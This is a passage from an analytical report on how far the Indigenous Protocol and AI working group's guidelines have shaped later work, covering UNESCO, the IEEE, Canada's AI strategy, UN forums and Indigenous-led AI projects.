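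### Six guidelines out of seven

One of the most detailed citations of the position paper is in *Inteligencia Artificial centrada en los Pueblos Indígenas*, a Spanish-language report on Latin America and the Caribbean from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto (2023) present the paper as a framework for designing AI around Indigenous peoples' priorities. They say it has seven guidelines but list only six, omitting the guideline that Indigenous protocols should shape how people govern AI. That guideline is the closest to the workshops' title. They don't explain the omission, so it may be an editing slip. An official who read only this version would not learn that a community's own customs should decide how people use the system, though they would learn that communities should control their data.

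Two of the other guidelines changed in translation. In the original, AI systems are part of the circle of relationships, and each community decides their place in it. In the Spanish version, they are "technological tools" rather than possible relations, and are closer to or further from Indigenous knowledge depending on the community.

The other change is arguably an improvement. The original makes a system accountable to Indigenous communities if it was developed by, with or for them. The Spanish version makes a system accountable to the communities where it is used, and so could apply to a national flood model that happens to cover an Indigenous community's river.

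González Zepeda and Martínez Pinto include the guidelines on non-humans and on the materials and energy behind AI, but their recommendations don't cover either subject or mention future generations. The recommendations are based on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and cover training, languages, data policy and jobs in technology. One is that designers should value ancestral knowledge for the benefit of humanity. UNESCO published the work but notes that the opinions are the authors' own, so citing the guidelines there doesn't change UNESCO's policy.

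### The chatbot that researchers decided not to build

The same UNESCO report describes a project in Mexico that changed course because of Indigenous principles, though not the Honolulu ones. Four researchers wanted to design a conversational agent together with Indigenous-language interpreters, whose working conditions are poorly documented. They held three workshops with the interpreters, on conversational agents, data sovereignty and experiences of gender.

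The agent needed a cohesive community of interpreters and needed interpreters to lead the work, but no such community existed and the participants were not in a position to lead. The researchers compared these findings with the CARE principles for Indigenous data and concluded that the agent was not viable. They had also written a research protocol and collaboration agreements that explain how they applied each principle.

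The case shows that short, general principles can affect a real decision if a team is willing to be stopped by them.

### A data standard from the IEEE

The working group had criticised the IEEE's draft guidelines on AI ethics for putting humans at the centre. In November 2025 the IEEE published a recommended practice on the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, meaning where the data came from and how people have used it since. According to IEEE (2025), the practice sets common parameters for this information so that Indigenous peoples can take part in decisions about current and future uses of the data.

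If a researcher recorded an elder's flood story in 1985, a provenance record could name the people and the river it came from and the conditions the elder set. A developer who found the recording in an archive forty years later would know whom to ask. But the standard is only a recommended practice, so it doesn't by itself require the developer to ask.

The standard came mainly from the data sovereignty movement. Baker (2025), in *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard*, credits Stephanie Russo Carroll, lead author of the 2020 article on CARE, with leading the work. The IEEE approved the project in June 2020, about four months after the date on the position paper, but timing alone isn't evidence that the paper influenced the project. Sapignoli and Hudson date the movement's first foundational workshop to 2015, well before the Honolulu workshops.

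*IEEE Provenance*, a page from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA), says the standard also covers data from Indigenous lands and waters, so the river can appear in the record as a source of data. That is useful to the people who look after the river, but it is a much smaller claim than Kite's claim that the materials themselves are stakeholders.

### Canada's national strategy

On the Indigenous leadership page of *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the government promises to support Indigenous self-determination over AI "in Indigenous contexts", to develop shared standards for training AI on Indigenous data, and to help communities build language models and land management tools. The page doesn't mention the workshops or visibly draw on the position paper's ideas about kinship. Two participants' work has still reached national policy, because the page names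 First Languages AI Reality, which Michael and Caroline Running Wolf helped to found, as a project to build on.

The page includes no budget, while on the next one the government promises $50 million to help Canadian creators use AI. In December 2025 the Assembly of First Nations had asked for dedicated funding for First Nations-led AI and language projects. It had also pointed out its lack of a seat on the task force advising the government on the strategy.

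Elsewhere in the strategy, the government treats energy and natural resources as a priority sector, where it wants AI to "optimize extraction." Under the working group's guideline on the whole supply chain, however, extraction is a harm that designers have to account for.

Canada has had a larger effect by paying for most of the workshops and most of the Abundant Intelligences research program. The program is the best-documented result of the Honolulu workshops, but so far it amounts to more research rather than a change in how other people build AI.

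### Has any developer changed a system?

People who attended the workshops did the technical work that follows most directly from them. Abdilla's incubator turned some of the Honolulu ideas into a design process and small experiments. In New Zealand, Whaanga joined a team in the Tikanga in Technology project, which ran from 2020 to 2025 and worked out ways to build cultural protocols into software.

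The researchers on that project had to lower their ambitions. They adapted existing technology instead of developing entirely new AI models, according to Sapignoli and Hudson, one of whom led the project. Te Taka Keegan, who headed Whaanga's team, thinks building a Māori generative model from scratch would cost too much, and suggests giving existing models controlled access to Māori knowledge in repositories that Māori run.

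Sapignoli and Hudson's survey of the field describes no company that changed a model, dataset or policy because of the position paper. This is only weak evidence that no company did, because they were studying Indigenous-led projects. A developer could also have used the guidelines without crediting them. But the guideline on accountability requires that the communities concerned be able to check such a change, which would be hard if it were uncredited.

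### AI on the UN's agenda

The United Nations gave its 2025 International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples the theme "Indigenous Peoples and AI: Defending Rights, Shaping Futures". Earlier that year, the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025), an advisory body, sent a recommendation on AI to UN bodies that work on it. *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI*, from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), summarises the forum's position as a call for the meaningful inclusion of Indigenous Peoples in the development, governance and use of AI.

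These texts show that AI had become an important subject for Indigenous peoples at the UN, but not that the Honolulu workshops made it one, since the data sovereignty movement had been asking for much the same things for a decade.

The forum also has little power to make anyone act on its many recommendations. Grist quotes a report that found too few mechanisms to follow up on them. The UN trust fund that supports the forum's work fell from more than $300,000 in 2021 to less than $50,000 in 2026, and only three countries still contribute.

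### Do later declarations keep the river and the descendants?

Abdilla co-wrote the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique, which came out of a community workshop in Australia in 2025, so it has a direct link to the Honolulu workshops. Sapignoli and Hudson describe it as a ten-year vision for AI based on Indigenous knowledge, participation in governance and care for Country. In Aboriginal usage, Country includes land, water and living things as well as people, so the communique keeps obligations to non-humans. Ten years is much shorter than Seven Generations, though it is a long time to plan for in AI.

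A gathering in Texcoco, Mexico, in February 2026 followed the workshops' method more closely than their subject. About 60 people from eleven countries attended, according to *Global Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence gathering* (2026), an account by the Māori research organisation Whakauae. Some came from Nigeria, Thailand, Brazil and Guatemala, whose regions had no representatives in Honolulu.

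The meeting opened with a ceremony in Nahuatl that acknowledged non-human powers and included offerings to the four sacred directions. The participants got to know each other before splitting into working sessions. On the last day, they worked on a communique for the Global Indigenous Data Alliance about applying data sovereignty to AI.

The narrowing is clearest in Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026), a statement to a UN expert meeting in Geneva in July 2026. It calls for consent, data sovereignty, funding and technologies that communities control, but doesn't mention descendants, animals or land. It also complains that governments, academics and businesses are turning Indigenous knowledge and languages into datasets for AI, and that many communities in Asia don't have reliable internet.

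The setting partly explains this. The caucus had a few minutes to address a body that deals with rights, and the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2025) had already discussed AI in a draft study on the right to data. A speaker can hold governments to the declaration on Indigenous rights that they have endorsed, but governments have made no commitments to stones.

Data rights can also protect wider obligations indirectly. A community that controls its recordings can apply its own rules about ancestors, seasons and rivers without explaining them to a UN committee. But a right to data gives the community no say over harm that involves no Indigenous data, such as a company mining copper upstream for servers that hold only tax records.

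Experts at the UN Permanent Forum's 2026 session also raised this problem, saying governments must prevent land-grabbing, water exploitation and mining connected with data centres, according to Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026). They were defending Indigenous peoples' territories, which differs slightly from saying that people have obligations to the land itself, but both positions would require a mining company to do many of the same things.

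Keolu Fox, who co-founded an Indigenous research institute in San Diego, and colleagues have proposed small data centres on tribal lands in the United States, according to Sapignoli and Hudson. The centres would run on renewable power under Indigenous stewardship. The proposal is modelled on the *ahupuaʻa*, a Hawaiian system for managing land and water from the mountains to the sea, in which people take what they need only if the environment can sustain it. Fox wants to count computers among the things that use the valley's resources. The idea is close to the working group's guideline on the supply chain, but it is still a proposal and deals more with power and water than with the metal in the machines.

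### Why has uptake been limited?

The participants were thinking first of their own communities, which partly explains the workshops' limited influence elsewhere. In a talk summarised by the University of Ottawa, Lewis said the next step was to work with computer scientists on a "Kānaka AI", based on a Hawaiian understanding of how to live in the world. Such a system could succeed without changing how Silicon Valley companies build AI. But the working group also meant its guidelines for outside developers, and by that measure a handful of citations is disappointing.

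The guidelines are voluntary, which also matters, but this can't be the main reason, because CARE is voluntary too. Sapignoli and Hudson report that CARE now exists in several languages and has entered national and international policy frameworks. CARE has an organisation to promote it, and it concerns managing data, which universities and archives already do. An archive can soon add a permissions field to its database, but it has no department that handles relations with rivers.

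Communities can't force a change because large companies control the most capable models. A community can train its own speech recogniser, as Te Hiku Media did, but for a general chatbot it will usually have to adapt a model whose owner has already chosen the data, hardware and default behaviour. Indigenous-led alternatives often rely mainly on research grants, and Sapignoli and Hudson note that funders frequently expect communities to fit their plans to outside frameworks.

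A large company could still adopt the guidelines voluntarily. The more likely obstacle is that it would have to trace where its minerals come from, share decisions with communities, and sometimes drop a product.

### Using the guidelines without picking them over

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group warned that outsiders select and misuse the parts of Indigenous knowledge that suit them. UNESCO's omission of a guideline shows that even sympathetic authors can leave out something important. Sapignoli and Hudson worry more broadly that governments and companies will acknowledge Indigenous AI while leaving their own systems "largely intact".

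They also warn against treating Indigenous peoples only as a source of alternatives to Western technology. At New Zealand's national kapa haka (Māori performing arts) festival in 2025, a group called Angitū performed a haka about the benefits and dangers of AI. The group had written part of it with ChatGPT and then refined it, a joke that an outsider looking only for ancient wisdom would have missed.

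Suppose a Danish company makes software that schedules hospital operations and has no connection with any Indigenous community. It can examine its own cultural assumptions and find out where the metal in its servers came from, because both tasks concern its own conduct. But it shouldn't name its chatbot after the Anishinaabe *skabe*, or helper, because it would gain an appealing image of service without any obligation to the helper or to the Anishinaabe.

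The company also shouldn't claim to follow the guidelines, since the working group gives all seven equal weight and several require a partner community. It could say which ideas it used, who wrote them, and which it left out.

The company also shouldn't look for a community just to complete the list. If a thousand companies did that, small communities would spend much of their time answering requests. The company needs a relationship with a community when it wants that community's language, stories or data, or when its software affects that community. It would then have to pay people for their time whatever they decided, and accept a refusal. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus says consent can't be reduced to "simply clicking a box", and that communities must decide through their own customary laws. Permission from one community wouldn't cover another, which may have different rules about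 the same kind of story.
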